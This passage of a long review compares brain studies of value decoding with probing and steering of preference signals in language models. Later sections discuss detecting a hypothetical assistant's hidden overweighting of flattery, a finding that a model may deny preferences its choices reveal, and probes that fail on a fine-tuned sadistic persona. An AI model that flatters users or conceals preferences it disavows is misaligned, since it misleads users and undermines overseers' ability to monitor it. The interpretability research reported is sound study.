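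The analysis plots each symbol's indifference point, the chance of winning at which a lottery is as attractive as the symbol, against the symbol's true chance of winning. The slope of the resulting line is 1 if the person uses what they learned without bias and 0 if they ignore it. With a slope of 0.5, someone would treat a symbol that wins 90% of the time like a 70% lottery, and one that wins 10% of the time like a 30% lottery.

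Garcia and colleagues found that people gave much too little weight to what they had learned from experience when the alternative was a described lottery. Participants did better when choosing between two symbols, which shows that they had learned the symbols reasonably well. Hwang and Chung (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Reproduction report of Garcia et al. (2023)* and reproduced all the results about indifference points. This makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but the reanalysis included no new participants.

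In *Experiential value neglect is robust to changes in learning architecture*, Pioger, Garcia and Palminteri (2025) ran three further experiments, each with about 100 new participants. They compared the slope for choices between a symbol and a lottery with the slope for choices between two symbols.

| How people learned about the symbols | Reduction in slope against lotteries, in standard deviations |
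|---|---|
| Always in the same pairs | 0.64 |
| In all possible pairs | 0.76 |
| Outcomes shown as numbers | 0.49 |
| Outcomes shown as lotteries | 0.39 |

The effect persisted when people learned the symbols in all possible pairs, which should have encouraged them to learn a value for each symbol instead of just which symbol to pick from each pair. It also persisted when the symbols' outcomes appeared in the same pie-chart format as the lotteries.

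Pioger and colleagues suggest that remembering a symbol's record takes effort, while a lottery's odds can simply be read. If so, the result is weaker evidence against a common currency than the title of the 2023 summary implies. People might value everything on one scale but use poor information about the symbols. For example, someone unsure of their memory might judge every symbol's value to be closer to the middle of the scale than it is. This would distort choices between symbols and lotteries but mostly cancel out between two symbols, because both values would shift towards the middle. Garcia and colleagues' controls for forgetting and poor learning are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but they don't rule out an effect of the effort of remembering.

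Whichever explanation is right, the value that choices imply for the symbol depends on the alternative. An experimenter training a decoder has to decide whether to label the symbol that wins 90% of the time as 90% or 70%, and the participant's behaviour supports both labels.

### Values that change while people choose

The value of a snack can also drift within a single session. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay, from nothing to $3, for each of 60 snacks. They then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks in the scanner, with each snack appearing seven times. They chose the snack with the higher stated price only 64% of the time, so a decoder that reproduced the stated prices perfectly would have predicted only 64%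 of their choices.

Psychologists usually attribute such inconsistency to noise. Zylberberg and colleagues argue that some of it reflects real changes in value, because people work out what a snack is worth as they deliberate. Seeing one salty snack may remind someone that they want salt, and this affects their next few choices. Their method starts from the stated prices and, after every choice, raises the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount and lowers the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged $0.18 per choice, so a typical person's value for a snack they picked all seven times would have risen by $1.26.

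These revised values predicted choices better than the stated prices did. This alone is weak evidence that values drift, since someone who keeps choosing a snack may have priced it too low at the start. But people who saw the same pair twice were more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together, which points to real drift. The revised values also better predicted how long people took to decide and better explained activity in the vmPFC, although the method used neither to set them. Some of what looks like decoding error may therefore come from comparing the brain signal with a price that is out of date.

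### Looking at an option or reaching for it

Sometimes a decoder fails in a new context because the brain still encodes value but in a different pattern of activity. In *Embodied reinforcement learning in the primate cortico-basal ganglia system*, Giarrocco and Averbeck (2026) recorded from eight connected brain regions while monkeys learned which pictures led to reward, responding with either eye movements or arm reaches. The population of cells encoded value along largely different directions for the two kinds of movement, even in regions that researchers usually expect to represent value independently of movement. Decoders trained on one kind of movement recovered much less information about value when tested on the other.

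A decoder's weights define one direction in the space of all the cells' activity. If value lies along a different direction, at an angle θ to the first, the reading is multiplied by cos θ. At 60 degrees, the decoder would detect half the signal, and at 90 degrees none of it. Knowing the range of values on offer doesn't correct for this, so the experimenter has to refit the decoder, or train it on both kinds of movement and hope that value lies along the same direction in both.

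*Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Grattan and Glimcher, 2014) found a more general signal. Two monkeys looked at any of 81 locations to earn three kinds of juice, and the activity of value-related OFC cells did not depend on the direction or size of the eye movement. This is consistent with the 2026 result, because a signal can be the same for every eye movement and still differ between eye movements and reaches, which the 2014 study did not compare.

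Recordings from single neurons in people suggest that the effect of context on the value signal may also depend on timing. Fransen's Caltech doctoral dissertation, *Neural Dynamics of Adaptive Value Computation in the Human Brain* (2026), compared choices between pictures with choices between actions. Before the choice, cells in the vmPFC and two other frontal areas broadly tracked the available values in both tasks. Different areas tracked the value of the chosen option in each task, the vmPFC for pictures and the anterior cingulate cortex for actions.

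### Orderings, rankings and magnitudes

Exact magnitudes of decoded value are the least likely to carry over to a new context. A change in the range of values on offer is enough to make them wrong, and correcting the error requires information about the new context that a decoder can't get from brain activity alone.

Readings are much more trustworthy within one context than across contexts. Rustichini and colleagues found that the average firing across 447 responses of offer value cells was close to a straight-line function of value. So a decoder fitted in a block can recover fine rankings of the options in that block, and roughly how far apart they are in value.

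When options are compared across contexts, those close in value are misranked before those far apart. In the cells that adapted halfway, the decoder read two drops in the narrow block as 3.3, which wrongly ranks them above three drops from the wide block but correctly ranks them below five. Palminteri's participants showed a similar pattern in their choices. They reversed the order of two symbols whose average payoffs differed by 25 cents, but not of the best winning and best losing symbols, which differed by 50. Broad orderings therefore have a fair chance of holding, provided that adaptation is partial and the decoder still reads the right direction. The results from eye movements and reaches show that the second condition can fail.

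Knowing only the broad ordering of options may not be enough to find a hidden value. In the earlier example of an assistant that gives flattery too much weight, the honest reply scores 10 and the flattering reply scores 7 instead of the intended 4, so the honest reply ranks first either way. If the signal adapted fully to the range set by those two replies, it would be 1 for the honest reply and 0 for the flattering one in both cases, hiding the flaw. Under divisive normalisation with σ = 1, the signal for the flattering reply would be 0.27 in the intended system and 0.39 in the flawed one, so a tester who knew what to expect could still notice the difference.

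## The argument that brains choose without computing value, and the reply

Range adaptation assumes that a cell encodes an option's value and then rescales it. A more radical interpretation of the same recordings is that a cell that fires strongly for apple in blocks with cereal, but weakly in blocks with raisins, only signals which of the two foods the monkey prefers. Hayden and Niv favour this interpretation in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). They point out that a relative signal results from a comparison, so it can't be an input to that comparison.

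They use "value" in a strict sense, to mean a single number for each option, on a scale that covers every kind of good and shows how much better one option is than another. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it usually does. For example, a very thirsty person may choose an orange over a car, and someone with a long way to go will choose the car, without working out what either is worth.

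### A rule that needs no values

Orderly choices don't prove that the chooser used a value scale. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) prove this for simple gambles in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions*. A standard model multiplies each gamble's chance of winning by its prize and picks the gamble with the higher product. Their alternative calculates the difference between the two chances as a share of their average, and does the same for the two prizes. It then picks the gamble that is better on whichever differs more, without computing a value for either gamble.

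Suppose gamble A offers a 60% chance of 5 drops of juice, and gamble B a 40% chance of 8 drops. A yields 3.0 drops on average and B yields 3.2, so the standard model predicts B. The alternative rule bases the choice on whichever differs more relative to its average, the chances or the prizes. The chances differ by 40% and the prizes by 46%, so this rule also predicts B, which has the larger prize. If B's prize falls to 7 drops, B yields only 2.8 drops on average and the prizes differ by only 33%, so both methods predict A.

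The two methods always agree. Write the chances as P + p and P − p, and the prizes as R + r and R − r. The first gamble pays more on average when

(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r)

which simplifies to

p/P > −r/R

The left side contains only chances and the right side only prizes, so no amount of choice data could show which method someone used for these gambles. Piantadosi and Hayden argue that it would also be hard to tell from brain recordings, because both methods predict similar signals.

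In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, a commentary on the proof, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) objects that the rule fails for goods of different kinds. Apple flavour is not larger or smaller than orange flavour, so the chooser must give each a subjective value before computing a difference. People make this kind of choice whenever they buy food. Padoa-Schioppa also argues that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), together with the effects of damage there, strongly suggest that economic choices depend on those signals.

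Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) reply in *Response* that the brain could use a lookup table that gives each flavour a number. With the table, the rule works without a value for the whole offer, but it still needs a value for each flavour, which is much of what a decoder of juice preferences is meant to recover. If grape scores 2 and apple scores 1, for example, the table already contains the exchange rate between them.

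### What else varies with value

Whatever influences a choice will correlate with the value that researchers infer from that choice. A monkey probably pays more attention to a juice it likes and reaches for it more vigorously, so a neuron whose activity tracks attention or vigour will seem to track value. Hayden and Niv note that experimenters can control for some of these factors but not all. For example, attention can shift without eye movement.

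A cell may also just respond to a particular juice or picture. With few options, such a cell can look like a value cell by chance. If its responses to three juices are random, they can fall in six orders, and in two of these the firing rises or falls steadily with value, so about a third of such cells would seem to track value. Hayden and Niv raise a similar worry about Rich and Wallis's decoder, which sorted trials into four levels of reward. The decoder could have succeeded by recognising four separate outcomes, without placing them on a scale of value.

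The best evidence against this explanation predates their paper. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) gave monkeys choices between bundles of two drinks. In one example, a monkey gave up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant juice to get 0.3 ml of grape juice, so bundles with quite different contents could be equally attractive. A cell that responds to the contents should respond differently to such bundles, but a cell that tracks their overall worth should respond to them equally.

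The researchers tested each cell with at least nine bundles, so its responses are unlikely to have matched the preference order by chance. When the alternative was nothing, 139 of 325 task-related cells responded similarly to equally attractive bundles and differently to better ones, even when the better bundle contained less of one drink. Another 68 cells also distinguished between equally attractive bundles. Decoders could tell better bundles from worse ones with more than 80% accuracy, but could not tell equally attractive bundles apart. They failed at this even when the researchers used all the cells, so the failure wasn't only a result of selecting cells that treated such bundles alike.

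Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that OFC responses also tracked the falling value of the rewards as monkeys drank more of them. A signal that only identified each drink would not change in this way. *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* reports similar signals in brain scans of people choosing between combinations of milkshakes. The signals in both studies could still reflect attention, since a more attractive combination probably draws more of it.

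### The neuroeconomic relativity problem

Hayden and Niv think it may be impossible even in theory to measure value in the brain independently of behaviour. Suppose we find a cell in a monkey's brain that tracks the value of apple juice perfectly. We then show the monkey the picture for apple juice many times without giving it any juice. The monkey starts to choose apple juice more often, and the cell fires more. Perhaps the juice is now worth more to the monkey, and the cell tracks its value. Or perhaps the juice is worth the same as before, and the cell tracks a bias the monkey has acquired towards picking it.

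If the cell hadn't changed, we still couldn't tell whether it was tracking a value that the monkey's choices no longer reflected or had never tracked value at all. To decide, we would need a measure of value that doesn't come from choices. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem, because there is no outside reference frame to check the measurement against.

They cite evidence that OFC activity changes when experimenters alter preferences by methods that should not affect economic value. This fits a preference signal only if the methods really do leave value unchanged, which the relativity problem makes hard to check.

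The problem matters most for hidden values. A decoder gets its scale from choices, so when its reading conflicts with a choice, we have no independent standard for deciding which to trust. Later behaviour can help. In the earlier example of an assistant that gives flattery too much weight, a reading of 7 for the flattering reply predicts that the assistant will flatter the user when the honest reply scores only 6. If it does, the reading was informative whether we call the 7 a value or a preference. But nobody could confirm a value that would never affect behaviour.

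### Two small rewards against one large one

Hayden and Niv ask for tests that use the mathematical properties of value. If cells encode value on a single scale, two offers of 0.1 ml of juice, presented together, should evoke about the same response as one offer of 0.2 ml with its own picture. The pair should be new to the animal, so that it can't have learned the combination as a separate outcome. Ideally, the response would also stay the same when mere exposure changed the animal's preference. Such a result would be much harder to attribute to attention or a shared movement.

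Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test, and no exact version seems to have appeared since. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, come closest. They scanned 14 people on three days each, for more than 900 trials per person. Participants bid up to $20 for foods, consumer goods and pairs of these items, then chose in the scanner between the items or pairs and a sum of money. Their bids for pairs fitted this formula, in dollars:

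value of pair = 0.83 + 0.73 × (value of one item) + 0.73 × (value of the other)

Two items worth $4 each were therefore worth about $6.67 together, not $8. A separate fit gives about $5.86 for two copies of the same $4 item.

In several areas of the prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained on single items could predict the value of pairs, and vice versa. In the vmPFC and OFC, only the decoder trained on single items transferred. So the brain seems to use much the same pattern for single items and pairs. But activity in the vmPFC rose less steeply with value for pairs than for single items, even though the two kinds of trial came in random order. A pair worth $4 and an item worth $4 would therefore produce different readings, which counts against a single fixed scale.

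The lower value of pairs is not evidence against value coding, because the participants themselves valued a pair at less than the sum of its parts. A fair test has to compare the pair with a single offer that the chooser finds equally attractive, so choices are again the standard for deciding which offers are equal. Hayden and Niv's version mostly avoids this problem, because the value of such small amounts of juice is probably close to proportional to their volume.

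### Four actions and a lost scale

Hayden and Niv also cite the actor-critic method from reinforcement learning. Like policy-gradient methods, it can produce a system that chooses well without storing a value for each option. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from a situation. The actor keeps a weight for each action and raises it when the action brings more reward than the critic estimated.

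| Action | Payoff | Values a value learner would store | Possible final weights in the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 drop | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 drops | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 drops | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 drops | 3 | 0 |

If the actor starts by choosing at random, the critic's estimate approaches 2.25 drops. Actions 3 and 4 yield more than this, so their weights rise, while the weights of the other two fall. Actions 3 and 4 are tied, so chance determines which one the actor settles on. Once the actor always chooses action 3, the critic's estimate reaches 3 drops, the prediction error falls to zero and learning stops.

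The actor now gets as much reward as possible, but its weights no longer show that action 4 yields three times as much reward as action 1. Before learning ends, the weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, which would make action 3 look almost five times as good as action 4. The critic can't supply the missing values, because it estimates only the value of the situation, not the reward from each action. This training objective doesn't preserve a mathematical link between an ideal policy and the values behind it, though some others do.

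Behaviour can distinguish a value learner from a policy learner. If we remove action 3, the value learner switches straight to action 4, while the policy learner has to learn again. Experiments with rats in Schoenbaum's laboratory gave some support to both accounts. The rats needed time to settle on an exchange rate between familiar flavours they had never compared, as a policy learner might. But they changed their choices immediately after eating their fill of one food, which a fixed policy cannot explain.

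Hayden and Niv also cite an experiment by Li and Daw (2011), in which people saw the outcomes of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. Behaviour and brain signals suggested that people adjusted their preferences for the two options in opposite directions, as though learning which to pick rather than what each was worth. Hayden and Niv interpret the reversed preferences in Palminteri's experiment the same way. But participants in Palminteri's experiment preferred the best winning symbol to the best losing one, which a pure policy learner would have had no reason to do.

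### Honeybees choosing a home

Hayden and Niv's example of a distributed choice is a honeybee swarm choosing a site for a new hive. Sites differ in about 20 ways, such as size, sunlight and safety from predators. Each scout typically checks only three or four of these and estimates them poorly. If the site seems good enough, the scout returns and advertises it to other bees. Sites compete for supporters, and support attracts more support until one site wins.

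No bee knows a site's total value, yet the number of bees advertising a site would correlate with its quality and help predict the swarm's choice. Hayden and Niv conclude that a signal that looks like value can arise without anything valuing the whole option. But the example also gives decoding some support. If different scouts check different features, their combined reports may reflect the site's overall quality much better than any single report, and a decoder combines signals from many cells in the same way.

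An early count of the scouts, though, gives some indication of each site's quality, while a late count mostly shows which site is winning, because the competition has exaggerated small differences. Similarly, a signal decoded from brain activity just before a choice could mostly reflect which option is winning rather than how valuable each option is.

### Options with no common scale

Padoa-Schioppa thinks that choices between different kinds of goods require subjective values. Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown, in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), argue that people often make these choices without any universal scale. On their account, people compare options by a "covering value", a standard that applies to the choice at hand. Suppose a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work)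 of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown think no exchange rate connects the two standards, but the university can still choose by picking one standard or counting how many standards each candidate wins.

Counting wins can produce preferences that no set of values could reproduce. The table ranks three flats, with 1 as the best.

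| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose flat A beats B on location and size, B beats C on location and rent, and C beats A on rent and size. Someone who picks whichever flat wins on more attributes will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A decoder that gives each flat one number and predicts that the higher number wins must get at least one of these choices wrong.

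Walasek and Brown draw on a review by Vlaev and colleagues, *Does the brain calculate value?* (2011), which divides theories of choice into three classes. In the first, people value each option and then compare the values; in the second, the comparison itself affects the values; and in the third, people compare options without computing values in the usual sense. Vlaev and colleagues also show that what people pay for pain relief depends strongly on how much money they have available, which would be surprising if people could easily convert pain and money into a common currency. But money can reasonably matter less to someone who has more of it, so this result counts against a common scale only if the extra money is too little to make such a difference.

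Choices are usually transitive, so cycles like the one with the flats can't be the norm. But Walasek and Brown can explain most of the brain evidence by saying that the signal shows how well an option meets whichever standard currently applies. Two juices probably share a standard, so juice experiments are a weak test of this view. If it is right, a decoder could accurately read research merit in one decision and teaching merit in another, but its numbers would not give an exchange rate between them.

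### Sripada's defence of the common currency

Sripada defends the common currency while accepting much of this criticism. In the example with four actions, Sripada would say that the learner used a common currency to set its weights, even though it doesn't use one when it acts. Sripada also distinguishes between valuing options and valuing the systems that recommend them. Suppose a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system simply recommends B. Their outputs have no common scale, but the brain could still estimate which system is more worth following, based on each system's past accuracy, speed and the effort it takes.

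The same idea applies to heuristics. A person can learn which shortcut works best in a given kind of situation, then use it without valuing the options. Sripada cites Lieder and Griffiths, whose model of this learning did better than three simpler models. But Sripada concedes that someone using a heuristic does not choose directly based on the options' values.

Sripada deals with context effects by separating the mechanistic common currency from the as-if version. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has a better personality, and candidate B, who works harder. A new candidate, S, is very similar to A. Adding S roughly halves the share who choose A but barely affects the share who choose B. Since the choice between A and B now depends on who else applied, no single utility function can summarise these preferences. This is a serious problem for the as-if version, which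 requires consistent choices.

A mechanism that uses value can still produce this result. In a model called multi-attribute decision field theory, attention moves between personality and work ethic, and the model keeps a running total for each candidate. Only B gains when attention is on work ethic, while A and S both gain when it is on personality, and which of them gets ahead is random. If attention is evenly divided, B wins about 50% of the time, and A and S about 25% each. All three totals are on one scale, although the resulting choices are inconsistent.

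Critics complain that a view this flexible can't be falsified. Sripada answers that the view depends on specific mechanisms that experiments could refute, and that it would be false in any domain where fixed rules or rankings alone explained people's choices.

The defence is less useful to someone who wants to read values from a brain. A currency used only during learning may leave no trace, and a signal for how much the brain relies on its habits would not show how much a person wants a mango. The running totals in decision field theory are values of options, but they depend on which other options are present. So Sripada could be right about the common currency even if no decoder could recover stable values.

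### Which objections threaten decoding

Many of Hayden and Niv's objections explain why decoding succeeds, so they can't show that it fails. A decoder that actually detects attention can still predict choices as long as attention and value are correlated. It will make mistakes when they aren't, for example if the animal stares at something it fears. Similarly, a relative preference signal can show which of two options will be chosen, but not how much either is worth alongside different options.

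Decoding the values of individual options fails if the system has no graded information about them when it chooses, as in the actor with final weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The OFC seems to have this information in the juice experiments, where offer value cells distinguish between larger and smaller amounts of a juice even when the monkey rejects it. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* also describes a causal link between these cells and choice, which makes it harder to dismiss their activity as a by-product of attention or movement.

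*The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca, 2022) reports that Padoa-Schioppa would accept a rival to his goods-based theory only if the neural activity supporting it was genuinely related to movement, varied with subjective value and did not merely follow the decision. These conditions suit a dispute about whether the brain values goods or actions, but they would not settle whether it computes value at all, because a learned tendency to choose an action would also vary with the value that researchers infer from choices.

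## A preference signal in language models: predicting and steering choices

The 2025 and 2026 experiments on language models closely resemble those on monkeys. Researchers collect choices, infer a value for each option, and look for that value in the system's activity.

### A utility scale fitted to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". A model may favour whichever option comes first, so they asked in both orders and combined the answers.

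Like a monkey's choices, a model's answers vary from one trial to the next. The researchers therefore fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84%, and the probability approaches 100% as the number grows. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean utility of 1.5, a horse 0.5 and a kayak 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, so the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1.

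| Choice | Difference in means | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in poverty over horse | 1.0 | 84% |
| Horse over kayak | 0.5 | 69% |
| Fall in poverty over kayak | 1.5 | 93% |

With these variances, the first two probabilities determine the third, so the third comparison tests whether one scale fits. If the variance of the model's valuation of the horse rose to 3.5, the square root would be 2 and the first probability would drop to 69%, even with the same means.

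The scale fits large models well. The largest models made intransitive choices on fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average.

So far this is only as-if utility. A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked, without the ranking influencing anything else it does, and the full title of the 2026 paper refers to "a utility-behavior gap". Mazeika and colleagues did find some connection between the rankings and less constrained choices. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

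The researchers also estimated exchange rates, like those between grape and apple juice. For N lives in a given country, they fitted

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

with separate values of a and b for each country. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If a were 1 for both countries, this would mean that b was about 2.3 higher for Japan, because ln(10) ≈ 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny such a preference when asked about it directly. A fitted utility can therefore reveal a preference that a model's statements hide, but the evidence for it still comes from choices.

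The researchers trained linear probes to predict each outcome's μ and σ² from a model's activations as it read that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted preferences almost as accurately as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. This is good evidence that the information is present in the activations, but the researchers did not steer the models with the probes' directions to test whether the models used it.

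### Preferences between conversations

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues applied the same method to conversations. They gave a model two transcripts, formatted as though it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They also estimated a zero point to separate good experiences from bad ones. Positive personal reflection scored +2.30, and attempts to make the model break its own rules scored −1.63.

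Ren and colleagues trained probes on twelve open-weight models. Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that the probes predicted preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the behavioural model fitted directly to the choices. The behavioural model's accuracy is roughly the most we could expect from a probe that predicts the same two numbers for each conversation, so the probes came close to the maximum. The result is comparable to finding that a weighted sum of activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) tracks subjective value, and it has the same weakness, since Ren and colleagues did not steer along the probe's direction either.

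In a test of a different kind of behaviour, models could use a command to end the conversation. They tended to use it more in conversations with low fitted utility, though the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. But a model that had learned which requests are inappropriate might both end those conversations and report disliking them.

A similar worry applies to the probes. Anyone could guess from the transcripts alone that a model would report preferring thanks to threats, and a probe could succeed in the same way, by recognising what a conversation was about.

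### Gemma and Qwen choosing their tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, designed their experiments to separate preference from content. They studied Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B. On each trial, the model saw two tasks, chose one and began to complete it, so its choice had a consequence, as it did for the people in scanners who bought snacks with real money.

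The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that set one value against another. The researchers used the model's choices to estimate a utility for each task. They then showed the model one task at a time and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt. The probe was a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant, like the decoders used on brains. Gilg and colleagues call its list of weights the preference vector.

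Gemma's list has 5,376 numbers, but the researchers fitted the weights on only 4,000 tasks. With more weights than tasks, a probe can usually match every utility exactly and still predict new ones badly. They therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

Σ(μᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + α(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

Here μᵢ is the fitted utility of task i and xᵢ is its list of activations. The first term measures the errors on the training tasks, and the second penalises large weights. They used another 1,000 tasks to choose α and kept the last 1,000 for testing.

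Recording one task at a time answers Hayden and Niv's objection that a value signal may be the result of a comparison, because Gemma had nothing to compare a single task with. Rich and Wallis had similarly trained their monkey decoder on single pictures.

The table gives the correlation between the probe's estimates and the fitted utilities. For the second row, the researchers trained the probe on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic.

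| Test | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar topics | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Tasks on an unseen topic | 0.834 | 0.872 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so the Gemma probe accounted for about 75% of the variation in utility on familiar topics and 70% on unseen ones. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, describes a Gemma probe with a correlation of 0.86 that correctly predicted 77% of choices between two tasks.

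Testing on unseen topics corresponds to McNamee and colleagues' tests across snacks, money and trinkets. Transfer between topics in Gemma and Qwen is much stronger than transfer between those categories in the brain, but the models' options were all written tasks and their recordings had no scanner noise.

High accuracy can also come from a mistake in the test. Kirin (2026) withdrew two such figures in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*. They measured how accurately a small neural network (95.2%) and a linear probe (84.5%) predicted, from a model's activations, which of two replies a person had preferred. The network had partly learned to favour the first reply, and the preferred reply always came first in the test. The linear probe's test included data derived from its own training pairs. Correcting these problems reduced accuracy to about 65% for the network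 and 61% for the probe. Gilg and colleagues avoided both problems by reading one task at a time and testing on separate tasks, with utilities from an independent round of choices.

### Separating preference from content

Suppose a model likes mathematics and dislikes harmful requests. A probe that detected only the topic of a task could predict many of the model's choices without reading any preference. To measure how well content alone predicts the same utilities, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that converts a text into a list of numbers summarising its content. The encoder had played no part in the choices, so this probe could use only information in the text itself.

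The probes on Gemma and Qwen both beat this baseline, and their lead widened on unseen topics. The earlier report used a smaller encoder, whose correlation on unseen topics was only 0.35, compared with 0.82 for Gemma. (Brain researchers rarely have such a direct control for content, although testing new snacks serves part of the same purpose.)

The earlier report also tested the base version of Gemma, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. A probe on its activations predicted the finished assistant's preferences on unseen topics with a correlation of 0.63. Much of what the probe reads may therefore be knowledge about tasks, or about what people like, that the model had before it acquired an assistant's preferences.

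A stricter test keeps the task the same and changes the preference. When the researchers told a model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's ratings of cheese-related tasks changed along with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.86 for mathematics problems about cheese, where a dislike of cheese could conflict with a liking for mathematics.

In another version, the prompt was a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence changed, saying that the character either was fascinated by a subject or found it painfully dull. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. Recognising the subject would not be enough to produce this result, because both versions mentioned it. The closest brain result is that OFC responses to the same drink declined as monkeys had more of it.

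However, a model has to represent what a character likes in order to write as that character. These tests show that the probe tracks the preference that currently governs the model's choices, but this preference may only reflect the role the prompt assigned.

The probe detects more than preferences between tasks. Without further training, it scored true statements higher than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. The models may prefer true statements, or the probe may detect a broader kind of approval that includes correctness. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is similarly ambiguous because it can track value at one moment and confidence at the next.

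### An assistant's probe and an evil persona

A language model's preferences depend on its persona, the character it plays in a conversation. Gilg and colleagues trained their main probe on the default assistant, then tested whether it could read the preferences of other personas, including an evil character who enjoys suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting.

They first took 500 harmful requests and rewrote each as a benign request on the same topic. For each request, they supplied a reply that fulfilled it and read the probe at the end of the reply. In Gemma's default persona, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower than the benign ones. Under the evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher. With the text encoder's probe, the harmful versions scored lower under both personas, by 3.23 points under the default persona and 1.01 under the evil one. The reversal in Gemma resembles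 the behavior of the OFC cells that fired for apple or not depending on whether it was the preferred food in that block.

The paper's appendix shows that this reversal is less general than the main result suggests. It was clean only in Gemma at the end of the reply. The gap between harmful and benign tasks shrank but did not reverse at the end of the reply in Qwen, or at the end of the user's request in either model. The encoder is also an imperfect control. It separated harmful from benign requests better than the preference vector did at the end of the user's message, and its ratings of true and false statements reversed when the prompt required lies.

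In a broader test, the researchers measured the evil persona's preferences over the full set of tasks. Its utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's. If the probe only estimated what the assistant would like, its predictions for the evil persona should also have correlated slightly negatively with that persona's utilities. They correlated at +0.243, so the probe must have read something about the persona's own preferences, though it explained only about 6% of their variation. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 with a similar character and activations read at a slightly different point, so the result may depend on the exact character or where the activations are read.

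The probes transferred better between most other personas. The researchers tested all 42 ordered pairs of seven personas, including the assistant, by training a probe on one persona and predicting the other's preferences. In every pair, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the target's preferences than the two personas' utilities did with each other. The probe's average correlation was about 0.44.

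The predictions were still biased towards the persona used for training. Across pairs that excluded the assistant, they had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's preferences but only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. Spreading 2,000 training tasks over four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on other personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

Transfer almost disappeared when the persona came from further training instead of a prompt. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to behave like a sadist. The default assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe worked well on its own persona, with correlations of 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. Preferences could therefore be read from both personas, but along different directions, much as value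 in monkeys lay along different directions for eye movements and reaches.

A test on a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a better result. For all 11 fine-tuned characters, a probe trained on the standard version predicted the character's preferences better than the standard version's own utilities did. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may compress different personas' preferences into a shared representation that larger models do not need. The two experiments also used different characters and training methods, so model size is only one possible explanation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's deployment setting also reshapes its preferences, which would be another reason to retest a probe outside its training conditions.

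### Steering Gemma's choices

To test whether the signal influences choice, the researchers steered Gemma as it read two tasks. They added the preference vector to the activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from the activations on the words of the other. They set the steering strength, c, as a fraction of the activations' average size.

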